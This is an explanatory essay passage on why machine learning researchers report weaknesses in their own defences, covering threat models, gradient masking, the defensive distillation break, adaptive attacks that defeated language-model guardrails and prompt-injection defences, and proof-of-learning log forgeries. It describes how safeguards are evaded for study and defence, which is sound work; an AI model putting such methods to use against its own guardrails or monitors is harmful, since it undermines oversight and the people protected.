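# Why machine learning researchers report weaknesses in their own published defences

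## What a defence claims and what it means for its authors to break it

In machine learning, a defence is a method that its authors claim will protect a model, its training data or its owner against a stated attacker. Some defences are meant to stop an image classifier from misreading a subtly altered picture. Others are meant to stop a chatbot from obeying instructions hidden in a web page, or a competitor from training a copy of a model on its answers. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 518 different defence papers in the bibliographies of just 16 survey articles, and many published defences have later failed.

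Outsiders often show that a defence fails, but sometimes the team that proposed it does. Suppose a team published a defence two years ago. Other groups have cited the paper, and a few have built the code into their own software. Now one of the authors breaks the defence with a new attack, while the paper is still online with its old numbers. What the team owes, and to whom, depends a good deal on exactly what the authors claimed.

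### The claim and its threat model

No defence works against every conceivable attacker. For example, someone who can rewrite the model's parameters will always win. Careful authors therefore state a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one there may be no experiment that could contradict the claim that the defence works.

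Nicholas Carlini, who by his own count has broken more than thirty published defences, describes a typical claim in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024). His example uses MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, and the attacker may shift every pixel by at most 0.3. The strongest papers claim that a model still reads about 95% of the digits correctly against such an attacker.

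That fixes what the attacker can do, but not what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its parameters. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs, but knows little else. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes adaptive attacks as white-box, but an attack can be one without the other. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a test of defences for AI systems that browse the web, the adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but never sees the model's weights. Conversely, a standard attack run with full access to the weights is white-box but not adaptive.

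Attackers can do much better once they adapt to a defence. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) concerns attackers who try to work out whether particular data was used in training. Their success is measured by AUC, a score on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. One defence, which removes selected telltale tokens, reduced a naive attacker's AUC to 0.548. Attackers who knew about the removal and looked for other traces brought it back up to 0.694.

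### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a team tests its defended classifier on 1,000 images. With no attack, the model gets 950 right. The team then attacks it within the stated threat model, and it still gets 600 right. The team publishes an ordinary accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack, of 60%. Two years later the same team writes a better attack under the same threat model, and the model gets only 100 right.

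The published 95% still holds, since no attack was involved in measuring it. The 60% is still an accurate record of the team's first attack, and anyone who reruns that attack should get about 600 again. But it is false as a measure of how well the model holds up within the threat model. Readers will have taken it as that measure because, under the threat model, the attacker could do anything within the limit, not just what the team had tried.

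The mathematics shows why the number could only go down. Carlini and colleagues give one common way to measure how badly a model *f* does under attack:

E [ max L( *f*(x′), y ) ], where the maximum runs over every x′ with D(x, x′) < ε

For each input x with true label y, the formula takes the altered version x′ within distance ε of x that does the most harm, as measured by L. The E averages that harm over all inputs. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the result is the share of inputs on which a perfect attacker could cause a wrong answer, and robust accuracy is one minus that share.

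The "max" usually can't be computed exactly, because nobody can search every altered version of an image. A real test instead uses the worst version that some attack found, and the true maximum may well be larger. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound. On the day of publication, the team knew that the true figure for its 1,000 images was at most 60%, and it now knows that the figure is at most 10%. The figure may be lower still, because an image counts as safe only if it survives every permitted attack. For example, if the old attack succeeds on 20 of the 100 images that survived the new one, the bound drops to 8%.

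The new result is a break, meaning a demonstration that a defence fails under the threat model its authors stated. If the better attack had shifted each pixel by 0.5 when the authors had promised safety only up to 0.3, the 60% figure would stand. Carlini and colleagues call results from outside the threat model important and useful research, but refuse to call them breaks.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a defence called antidistillation sampling. Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The defence alters the teacher's choice of words so that its answers stay useful to customers but teach a student badly. The original evaluation assumed an attacker who asks each of 5,231 questions once and trains on all the answers. Libon and colleagues first kept to those terms and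 only deleted the repetitive passages that the defence tends to leave in the answers. This took no extra questions and no knowledge of the defence, and it raised the student's accuracy significantly above the published figure. It seems fair to count that against the original claim.

They also tried letting the attacker write the opening words of the teacher's answer, which some commercial services allow and others no longer do. The defence's authors had not tested against such an attacker, though it is useful to know what one can do. A team that finds this second kind of weakness in its own work has no false number to correct, but some readers may have assumed the defence covered more than the team claimed.

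### Why passing tests never completes the proof

The 60% figure was fragile from the start because claims for a defence are, in the terms Zhang borrows from logic, "implicitly universal", while claims for an attack "need only be existential". Saying that 600 images are safe means that no permitted alteration to any of them would fool the model. To refute this for a given image, an attacker needs only one alteration that works.

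"No permitted alteration" includes trivial ones. Carlini found a defence, published at a leading security conference, whose authors reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker may shift each pixel by up to 0.5. A shift of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture into a plain grey square. If the attacker does that every time, the model can only guess among ten digits, so its accuracy cannot exceed 10%. The authors had run more elaborate attacks, but the failure of those attacks did not make the reported accuracy correct.

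Random testing is also unlikely to reveal rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing even one failure, but an attacker deliberately searches for the inputs that cause one.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, made the general point for computer security: people can observe that a system is insecure, by watching it fail, but nothing they can observe establishes that it is secure. A quiet record may only mean that nobody has found the flaw yet. (Herley's own six-letter password at a large online shop had lasted fifteen years when he wrote, and few people would conclude that six letters are enough.)

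As early as 2016, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* warned that a defence which stops a sub-optimal attack may not stop others. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent language model defences with methods tuned to each one. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original authors had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Because the team chose which defences to attack, the results don't give a failure rate for the field, but they do show that a near-zero figure can mean little when nobody has adapted the attack to the defence.

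Mathematical proof is a partial solution. For some models, one can prove that no alteration below a given size will change the model's answer on a given picture. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they exist, but note that they generally cover a specific set of examples and give no assurance about new pictures. NIST adds that the widely used algorithms in modern AI systems lack information-theoretic security proofs, the strongest kind, and that people adopt many protective measures because they appear to work in practice.

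So a break alone is poor evidence of bad conduct, because a team can try hard, publish a figure of 60% in good faith and still be wrong. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) goes further and treats counterexamples as the normal way for security claims to improve, much as the philosopher Karl Popper thought that scientific theories improve through refutation. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) likewise does not demand that published defences be perfect, but expresses the hope that breaking one should at least require a new idea. Whether a particular team tried hard enough is a separate question, which depends on the technical ways an evaluation can go wrong.

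### Who finds the failure, and when

The same attack with the same result means different things depending on who runs it and when. If the team runs it before publication, it is ordinary testing. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to change their frame of mind once they have a defence, and to try as hard as they can to show that it is useless. If the team finds at this stage that the figure is 10% rather than 60%, it can repair the method, drop it or publish the 10%, and no reader has yet believed the 60%.

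In a self-report, a defence's authors state publicly, after publishing it, that it is weaker than they had claimed. In the invented case, the team would have to tell readers, in a place they can find, that the true figure is 10% or less. Mentioning it to a colleague or silently changing the code would not count.

In a third-party break, people outside the team find the failure and report it. Outsiders often want the authors' help, which can make a third-party break harder to distinguish from a self-report. According to the acknowledgements in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, the honeypot team gave its attackers code and discussed the defence with them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) covers thirteen defence papers, and authors from twelve of them replied to the attackers and confirmed that the results were accurate. This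 cooperation is creditable, but it isn't a self-report, because outsiders found and reported the failures.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes attacks on four successive versions of one defence's code. The attackers broke every version, the fourth by inserting a single minus sign, but they could not get the defence's authors to check that the last attack worked.

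### What an attacker gains

A report that a defence fails usually shows how to break it. This makes it dual-use research, which helps both the people who protect systems and the people who attack them. In the invented case, the team's new attack lets a stranger make the model fail on 850 of the 950 images it normally gets right, up from 350 with the old attack.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* addressed this in 2020. Its authors had told the defences' creators before publishing, did not believe that any deployed system relied on these defences, and judged that the paper would help other researchers far more than malicious readers. The second reason is harder to take for granted today. Libon and colleagues report that several major providers now run defences of the general kind they studied; OpenAI, for example, shows users only a summary of its o-series models' reasoning.

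An old rule from cryptography implies that a machine learning defence should hold even when its design is public. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. The second, as translated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

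A defence may still keep some secrets, just as a cipher keeps its key secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the defender draws afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

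A team therefore cannot excuse its silence by arguing that the defence works as long as nobody learns how it is built. But the principle covers only what designers and testers should assume about the enemy, not what anyone should publish. A working attack also gives away more than the design does, since someone who has only the design must still find the flaw. The time that takes varies. The very experienced people who attacked the honeypot defence needed two and a half hours from first opening the code to the final break. Keeping quiet about a flaw that is this easy to find does not protect anyone for long.

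### Where a duty to report could come from

A duty to report could have three sources. The first is readers who build on the result. Carlini and colleagues tell researchers who compare their work with an earlier defence to make sure that nobody has broken it, which they cannot do when only the team knows. The second is people who rely on the tool, many of whom will never read the paper. Libon and colleagues have policymakers and company lawyers in mind, and argue that a deployed defence with overstated coverage may do more damage than no defence, because it crowds out better ones. The third is the law or the rules of the venue that published the paper, which may require a report whatever the authors think of its usefulness. These sources may not all apply to the same defence. One that nobody installed may have dozens of later papers that rely on its 60%, while a popular tool may have thousands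 of users and hardly any citations.

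## Why authors' own tests miss the weakness

In the invented example, the team published a robust accuracy of 60% because its first attack was too weak. Competent researchers have made the same mistake many times, usually for technical reasons that are hard for a project's own team to notice.

### A weak attack in training and in testing

Adversarial training is a defence in which the designers train a model on altered images until it classifies them correctly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write its goal as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is to find

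min over θ of E [ max L( *f*(x + δ; θ), y ) ], where the maximum runs over every δ that changes each pixel by at most ε

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and δ is the change the attacker adds to the image x. The inner "max" is the worst loss an attacker can cause on one image, which is also what researchers try to measure when they test the finished model. The outer "min" means choosing the parameters that make this worst loss, averaged over the training images, as small as possible.

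Training, like testing, can only estimate that maximum by running an attack. A weak attack makes a model look too robust in a test, and the problem is worse if the same team also trains with that attack, because the model learns to resist it in particular. The designers of thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel's brightness into a string of ones and zeros, built their own attack and used it for both training and testing. They reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80%, then ran a stronger attack within the same limit and got 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 47%. The encoding had therefore made the model less robust, although its designers' test showed a large improvement.

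### How a defence hides the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets slightly brighter. The attacker's program computes the gradient by working backwards through the network, moves each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, takes one such step. Iterative attacks take many, between 100 and 10,000 in Athalye and colleagues' experiments.

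Thermometer encoding can cause a gradient-based attack to miss a weakness. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.68 becomes the string 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.69 doesn't change the string or the loss, so the gradient is zero. The attack program has no direction to move in and finds nothing. But raising the brightness to 0.71, which is within the permitted change of 0.031, adds another 1 to the string, and enough changes like that across the image may well fool the model.

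This is called gradient masking. The defence hides the gradient that attacks follow but doesn't remove the weakness. Athalye and colleagues got past it by running each image through the real encoding but computing the gradient as though the encoding were smooth instead of stepped. The resulting directions were slightly wrong, but good enough for the attack to work over many iterations.

Randomness can have the same effect. If a defence resizes every image by a random amount, a gradient computed for one size is little use for the next, so the attacker has to average over many sizes. In very long chains of computation, the gradient may also shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large before it reaches the image. Designers often cause these problems by accident.

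### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case is defensive distillation. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed it for image classifiers. Researchers distil a network into a second network of the same design, hoping the second will be harder to fool.

The method depends on the network's last layer, which turns a score z for each class into a probability:

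probability of class i = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T), where the sum runs over all classes j

T is called the temperature and is usually 1. A higher T pushes the probabilities closer together. The designers trained the first network at a high temperature and used its probabilities as labels for the second. They trained the second network at the same temperature, then set T back to 1 before using it.

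On handwritten digits, an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels succeeded 95.89% of the time against the ordinary network and 0.45% of the time against the distilled one. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Papernot and colleagues also found that distillation had shrunk gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰, and they took this as the explanation. They reasoned that if small changes to an image barely move the output, the model must be smooth and should therefore be hard to fool. They warned that other attacks might still succeed, but also wrote that, even for an attacker who knew about the defence, it was "not clear how he could exploit this".

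The gradients had in fact shrunk because distillation made the network's scores much larger. During training at T = 100, the last layer divides every score by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. When T is set back to 1, those scores are no longer divided. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, the 2016 paper that broke the defence, found that the absolute values of the scores for an image added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

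Suppose an ordinary network scores the winning class 5 points above the runner-up. The runner-up's probability is then e⁻⁵ times the winner's, or about 0.7% of it, and a small change to the image shifts that ratio enough for an attacker to notice. If every score grows a hundredfold, the ratio becomes e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores as zero. A slightly altered image also gives zero, so the gradient vanishes. But multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change their order, which alone determines the model's answer, so in this example the model is exactly as easy to fool as before.

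The original attack, as published, used the scores instead of the probabilities. It gave a change in a very unlikely class's score at least as much weight as a change in the top class's score, and larger scores made that flaw much worse. The defence's designers told the attackers that their own tests had used the probabilities, in which case the gradient would have vanished. Dividing the scores by T again before computing the gradient fixes both problems. With this and two smaller changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the attackers had tuned their method to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation had helped. The attackers wrote that the first attack had failed "due to superficial reasons".

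Papernot and McDaniel (2016) added a second test in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, a short report dated 19 July 2016 that does not mention the break. They tried the fast gradient sign method, and its success rate fell from 88.03% to under 1.5%. That attack also needs the gradient, so it would fail for the same reason as the first, and the result is not independent confirmation that the defence works.

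By the following year, Papernot and McDaniel had changed their account. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), they wrote that the defence "can now be evaded" and named gradient masking as one cause. They also described an attack that needs no gradient from the defended model. The attacker trains an undefended imitation, finds images that fool it, and sends those images to the real model. Four of the defence's five designers had helped write the paper that demonstrated this attack.

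The word "now" implies that progress in attacks caused the failure, which seems only partly fair. The 2015 paper had itself pointed out that images which fool one network often fool another, so a test with an imitation needed no new idea. The 2016 break slightly modified an attack that the designers already had.

Papernot and McDaniel's new variant kept the temperature at 1 throughout and taught the model to put doubtful images in an extra "outlier" class. This time they tried attacks from imitation models, both defended and undefended, which worked about as well as direct attacks. If the gradient had still been masked, the attacks from imitation models should have worked much better. They tested the variant only on handwritten digits, called the evaluation preliminary and said only that the variant was "less likely" to suffer from masking. Papernot later joined Carlini and others in writing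 *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the guide to testing defences.

### The defences accepted at ICLR in 2018

Athalye and colleagues checked how common the problem was by examining the defences accepted for ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They selected the nine papers that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without a mathematical proof. This excluded two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. One of the nine described a method for detecting altered images, which its authors did not intend as a defence.

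Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Staying within each paper's own threat model, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two papers both used forms of adversarial training, and their claims stood. One conference in one year is a small sample, but the attackers took every paper that met their criteria, so the result says more about the field at that time than a count of hand-picked targets would. (The 2020 study of thirteen defences continued the exercise with newer papers.)

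One team, whose defence switches off parts of the network at random, had tested it with a single gradient step. Another team, whose defence resizes images at random, considered attacks that allowed for a few fixed sizes but dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran the broader attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. A third team, whose defence cleans up each image with a second model before classifying it, ruled out an attack on the whole chain because it expected the gradients to vanish and the attack to need too much computation. The defence's claimed accuracy of 46% fell to 9%.

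The last two teams had thought of roughly the right attack but decided against it. Difficulty is a poor reason to leave an attack out, because a later attacker may find an easier approximation that works just as well.

### Checks that authors can run on themselves

Masked gradients tend to produce results that should be impossible, which a team can look for in its own tables. An attacker who knows everything about a model can do whatever a less informed one can, so a black-box attack should never beat a white-box one. An attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step. Random guessing should not find fooling images where a gradient attack finds none. An attack should get stronger as the limit on changes to the image rises, and it should always succeed when there is no limit.

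The thermometer team's published results contained a contradiction of this kind. Images that fooled a different model cut the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, which had full access, cut it only to 80%. Anyone comparing the two numbers could have seen that the direct attack was not working properly. But Athalye and colleagues warn that such signs may not reveal every case.

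A more active check is to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes one such check, called the binarization test. For each test image, the evaluator removes the defended network's last layer and makes many randomly altered copies of the image, some well inside the permitted limit and some exactly at it. The evaluator then trains a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every copy at the limit is a successful attack on the original image. If it doesn't, the evaluator skips that image.

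The defence's developers now run their own attack on this rigged network and score it by the share of images on which it succeeds. Since a successful alteration always exists, a good attack should score close to 1, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. The test also includes a purely random search with a similar number of tries, to check that the planted examples are not too easy to find.

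Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen peer-reviewed defences, and eleven evaluations failed. The lowest score they describe, 0.04, belonged to a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had yet broken, and it meant that the attack had missed the planted weakness on 96% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues read the code and found that some of the network's internal statistics kept changing while the attack ran, which altered the model's behaviour. They froze these statistics and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The score rose to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

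A low score shows that the attack was too weak to support the claim, but it does not by itself show that the defence fails, and a pass does not show that the evaluation is sound. Two flawed evaluations passed, which Zimmermann and colleagues count as false positives. In one, a working attack pushed each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not reveal this because the rigged network never starts with a wrong answer. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Stronger attacks eventually broke all thirteen defences, so the study also doesn't show how often the test would cast doubt on a sound defence.

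### What has changed by 2025 and 2026

Those results all concern image classifiers from before 2025, and the details about particular defences are now only of historical interest. More recent evidence suggests weak testing is still common.

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors, published between 2018 and 2025. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and later triggers with a particular pattern in the input. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). The reviewers write in their introduction that authors almost never test against adaptive attackers, which is hard to reconcile with this count. Still, roughly four papers in ten did not consider one, years after the distillation case, and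 the count does not show how hard the others tried.

Authors had tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The newest of the five attacks they used most often dated from 2021. Abad and colleagues then ran a selection of the defences themselves. On ImageNet-1K, only one blocked nearly all the attacks while keeping the model useful, and two that had done well on the smaller image sets did not. People choosing a defence for a real system will usually want to know about a failure on ImageNet, even though it does not refute a claim about handwritten digits.

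A guardrail is a separate program, often itself a model, that checks each request to a chatbot and blocks the harmful ones. The chatbot may also refuse harmful requests, and published safety figures usually add the two kinds of refusal together, which makes it hard to tell how much the guardrail contributes. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separated them by counting how often the guardrail's fixed refusal message appeared. In each setting, the researchers sent 100 harmful requests disguised by an encoding. The guardrail blocked 28 to 30 and the chatbots refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail produced only 41–45% of the refusals.

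They then repeated the test but gave the guardrail the plain request behind the disguise, which no guardrail in real use would have. It blocked 98 of 100, and its share rose to 99%. (The 0% in the title comes from requests sent as pictures, which a text-only guardrail never receives.) Installing the guardrail reduced the attacker's success by 38 to 59 points when it received the plain request, but by only 9 to 20 points in the realistic setting. For a different defence, the largest measured benefit fell from 63 points to 3, which was no longer statistically significant.

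A stronger attack would not have exposed this error, because the attack was the same both times. Zhang and colleagues traced it to the evaluation code, which stored only one version of each prompt and so could not distinguish the prompt the attacker sent from the one in the benchmark. They also examined four other released test programs and a widely used benchmark, and found places where the same mistake could occur but no other published figure that it had inflated. The evidence so far does not show that the error is widespread.

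In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that such difficulties will grow. The formula for robust training shows why. For images, the maximum is taken over changes of at most ε per pixel, and the loss depends on whether the label is right. For a chatbot, the maximum is usually taken over every possible text, because the attacker can type anything, and "harmful" has no formal definition that could replace the loss. Gradients are also much less useful for text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still found better attacks than automated methods did. A team testing its own defence therefore can't rely on a standard program to find the worst case.

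Many teams now use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but the judge makes errors too. If an attack fools both the defence and the judge, the team will count it as a failed attack. In the extreme case, a defence could use the same judge as a filter and reject every answer it flags, which would guarantee a perfect score. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* is a position paper, so it offers arguments and cases, not a measured trend. But its argument fits what happened to language model defences in the same year, when Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve they attacked.

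### The designers as testers

The people who designed a defence have some disadvantages in testing it. The distillation team believed that small gradients meant robustness, designed a defence that made gradients small, and then tested it with attacks that needed large gradients. They relied on the same assumption in both the defence and the test, so the test could not show that the assumption was wrong. An outsider who doesn't share the assumption may spot the problem quickly.

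Designers also have limited time, and developing a good attack can be a research project in itself. Outsiders can put all their effort into it, whereas the team that called the broader attack "computationally impossible" had already built a defence and tried three kinds of attack on it.

Designers also have a stake in the result. If their attack fails, the paper is nearly finished, but if it succeeds, they may have no paper. This can bias how even honest people look for bugs. A team that measures a robust accuracy of 1% will suspect a mistake and check the code. It has much less reason to check if it measures 60%, even though a bug in the attack could easily produce that number, as one did for Sarkar and colleagues' defence.

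In other respects, the designers are the people best placed to find a flaw. They have the complete code and the trained models, which outsiders often lack. When Athalye and colleagues did their study, only four of the nine papers had complete source code available. About 80% of the backdoor papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed provide code, but dozens still do not. The designers may also remember failed runs that never reached the paper, which are good places to start looking, such as settings at which the defence collapsed or an attack that almost worked before they moved on.

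The designers of a defence can sometimes easily measure things that outsiders have to guess. Whoever runs a guardrail knows its exact refusal message and can count how often it appears, while an outsider has to infer from response times and wording whether the guardrail or the chatbot refused. Designers still have these advantages when they return to a defence after publication. The team behind proof-of-learning, a protocol for showing that someone did the work of training a model, had them when it re-examined its own proposal.

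## A worked case: the proof-of-learning team returns to its protocol

Training a large model is expensive, but copying a trained one costs almost nothing. If two companies claim the same model, its weights (parameters) don't show which of them trained it. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that the owner keep a detailed log of the training run, which a thief who stole only the finished model would lack. A court or some other verifier could then repeat parts of the run and check the results against the log. The same check would let a company confirm that outside contractors had done the training it paid for.

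The central claim was that forging a log takes at least as much computation as training the model. In the team's threat model, the attacker has the finished weights, the model's design, the training settings and the training data, but doesn't know the random choices made in the original run. The team wanted the claim to hold even for logs that pass the check despite containing false steps. So a forgery that passes and takes less computation than training disproves the claim, even if a perfect verifier would have rejected it.

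Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) demonstrated forgeries of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. Hengrui Jia, Mohammad Yaghini, Christopher Choquette-Choo, Natalie Dullerud, Anvith Thudi, Varun Chandrasekaran and Nicolas Papernot wrote the 2021 paper. All seven also wrote the 2022 paper, together with Congyu Fang. A reader could easily miss the overlap, because the 2022 paper refers to the earlier team as "Jia et al." throughout, as authors under anonymous review usually must. Papernot had already had a similar experience as first author of the paper that proposed defensive distillation.

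Both papers predate 2025, and researchers have since proposed other protocols. But the case is unusually well documented, because the original claim, an outside attack and the team's answer are all public.

### How the verifier checks a log

Training changes the weights in many small steps, each computed from a small batch of data. The owner saves a copy of the weights, or checkpoint, every *k* steps, and records which data each step used. To check one stretch of the log, the verifier loads the checkpoint W<sub>t</sub>, repeats the next *k* steps on the same data and arrives at some weights W′<sub>t+k</sub>. The stretch passes if these are close enough to the next checkpoint in the log:

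d( W′<sub>t+k</sub>, W<sub>t+k</sub> ) ≤ δ

Here d is a distance between two sets of weights, such as the straight-line distance. The verifier can't require an exact match, because the hardware and its software introduce small random differences on each run. The threshold δ therefore has to be larger than this noise but smaller than a reference distance, which is the distance between two models trained separately with different starting weights and a different order of data.

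Jia and colleagues measured both limits on ResNet-20, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data), or 78,000 steps in total. The error was about 0.001 of the reference distance when they repeated single steps, but 0.955 when they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. Noise had built up until the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the error only to 0.569. A verifier therefore has to check short stretches, each starting from a logged checkpoint.

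Checking every stretch would mean repeating the entire training run, so the verifier checks only the *Q* largest updates in each epoch, where an update is the change from one checkpoint to the next. The team had in mind a thief who briefly trains a new model and then splices that log onto the stolen weights, leaving one enormous jump in an otherwise genuine record. In the team's test, a verifier who checked the largest update in each epoch would always find the jump, while one who spent the same effort on random steps would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

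An invented example shows how the check works. Suppose separately trained models end up 70 units apart, close to the 71.5 that Fang and colleagues later measured for this network. Hardware noise shifts a repeated stretch by at most 0.2. The verifier sets δ at 0.5 and *Q* at 2.

In one epoch, the log contains four updates with lengths 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 0.9. The verifier repeats the first two and lands 0.15 and 0.10 away from the logged checkpoints. Both distances are below 0.5, so the epoch passes. If one of the updates were a splice of length 70, the verifier would check it first. Ordinary training moves the weights by about 3 in a stretch, so the repeated weights would end up at least 67 away from the logged ones, and the log would fail.

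### An outside team breaks the protocol

The first public break came within the year, when Zhang, Liu and colleagues at Zhejiang University published *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They used the attacker's access to the training data to alter training images very slightly, so that training on them would appear to lead from one invented checkpoint to the next.

They described three attacks. The first, which they call a strawman, did not work. On CIFAR-10, its error was 0.28 of the reference distance, compared with 0.03 for an honest log. The other two passed the check and took less time than honest training, provided the forged run was a suitable length. On CIFAR-10, the second attack did both with forged runs of 1,000 to 4,000 steps, compared with 78,000 steps in the honest run. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the range was only 1,300 to 1,700 steps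 for the second attack and 1,500 to 4,000 for the third. The attacks could succeed even when the forger used the slowest of four graphics processors and the owner used the fastest.

Fang and colleagues accepted the conclusion that the protocol was not secure, but objected to how the critics had reached it. Neither team could get the first attack to work. Fang and colleagues argued that the second relied on the attacker being able to choose the checkpoint interval. On CIFAR-100, the critics had used an interval of 100 steps and a δ of 0.1, which lets the repeated weights differ from the logged ones by up to a tenth of the reference distance. The attack failed when the original team made both values ten times smaller, so a verifier could block it by insisting on a short interval.

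This objection has some force, because an attack that works only at generous settings doesn't show that the protocol fails at strict ones. But Jia and colleagues had written that saving a checkpoint roughly once per epoch, or every 390 steps, could be enough. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter interval of 100 steps, because an interval of 390 would have let the verifier check only one update per epoch. Jia and colleagues also treated the interval mainly as a question of how much storage the owner could spare, so Zhang and colleagues had some reason to think that the person submitting the log would choose the interval.

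A shorter interval also requires more storage. The owner in the CIFAR-10 experiment stores 200 copies of the weights with one checkpoint per epoch, and 7,800 with one every ten steps. For a network with 270,000 weights, 7,800 copies take up only about 8 gigabytes. For a model with a billion weights and a run of the same length, they would take up about 31 terabytes.

Two of the team's own results are also hard to reconcile. The team says the critics' second attack failed on CIFAR-100, but reports in a caption that it passed on both image collections at a stricter setting, with δ at 0.008. The caption doesn't give the checkpoint interval.

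### Three assumptions behind the protocol

Most of the 2022 paper is about the team's own reasoning. Fang and colleagues identified three assumptions that the protocol needed but nobody had justified.

They call the first reproducibility. When the verifier repeats a step that an honest owner logged, the two results should differ by less than some bound δ at every point in training. The 2021 paper had assumed that noise behaves the same way throughout, so one fixed value would be enough. But a value large enough for the noisiest honest step is too loose for many others. In the invented example, suppose the log contains an update of length 0.1, and repeating it gives an update of length 0.08 at right angles to the first. The two results are 0.13 apart, well below the threshold of 0.5, so the update passes despite the difference in direction.

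This assumption failed in practice. The team forged logs that passed with a fixed δ of 0.008 times the reference distance, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even when the verifier repeated every update. The verifier can't fix this just by lowering δ, because logs from honest training would then fail. The attacker also doesn't need to know δ exactly, since any usable value has to be larger than the hardware noise.

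The second assumption is that the small subset of updates a verifier checks is representative, meaning that if any update in the log is false, at least one in the subset is false too. Choosing the largest updates doesn't guarantee this, because it ignores how the updates depend on one another. An attacker who can influence which updates are largest can influence which ones the verifier checks. With *Q* set to 5, the team's forged logs passed every time, as long as the verifier checked no more updates than the attacker expected.

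So the *Q*-largest rule also failed in practice, and it is unknown whether a better rule exists. Some runs may have no representative subset smaller than the full log, and nobody knows how to find one when it does exist.

Cheapness is the third assumption. Suppose the verifier were perfect and accepted only logs in which every step was genuine. A thief could still try to construct a new, fully genuine run that happens to end at the stolen weights. The assumption is that this costs at least as much, on average, as honest training:

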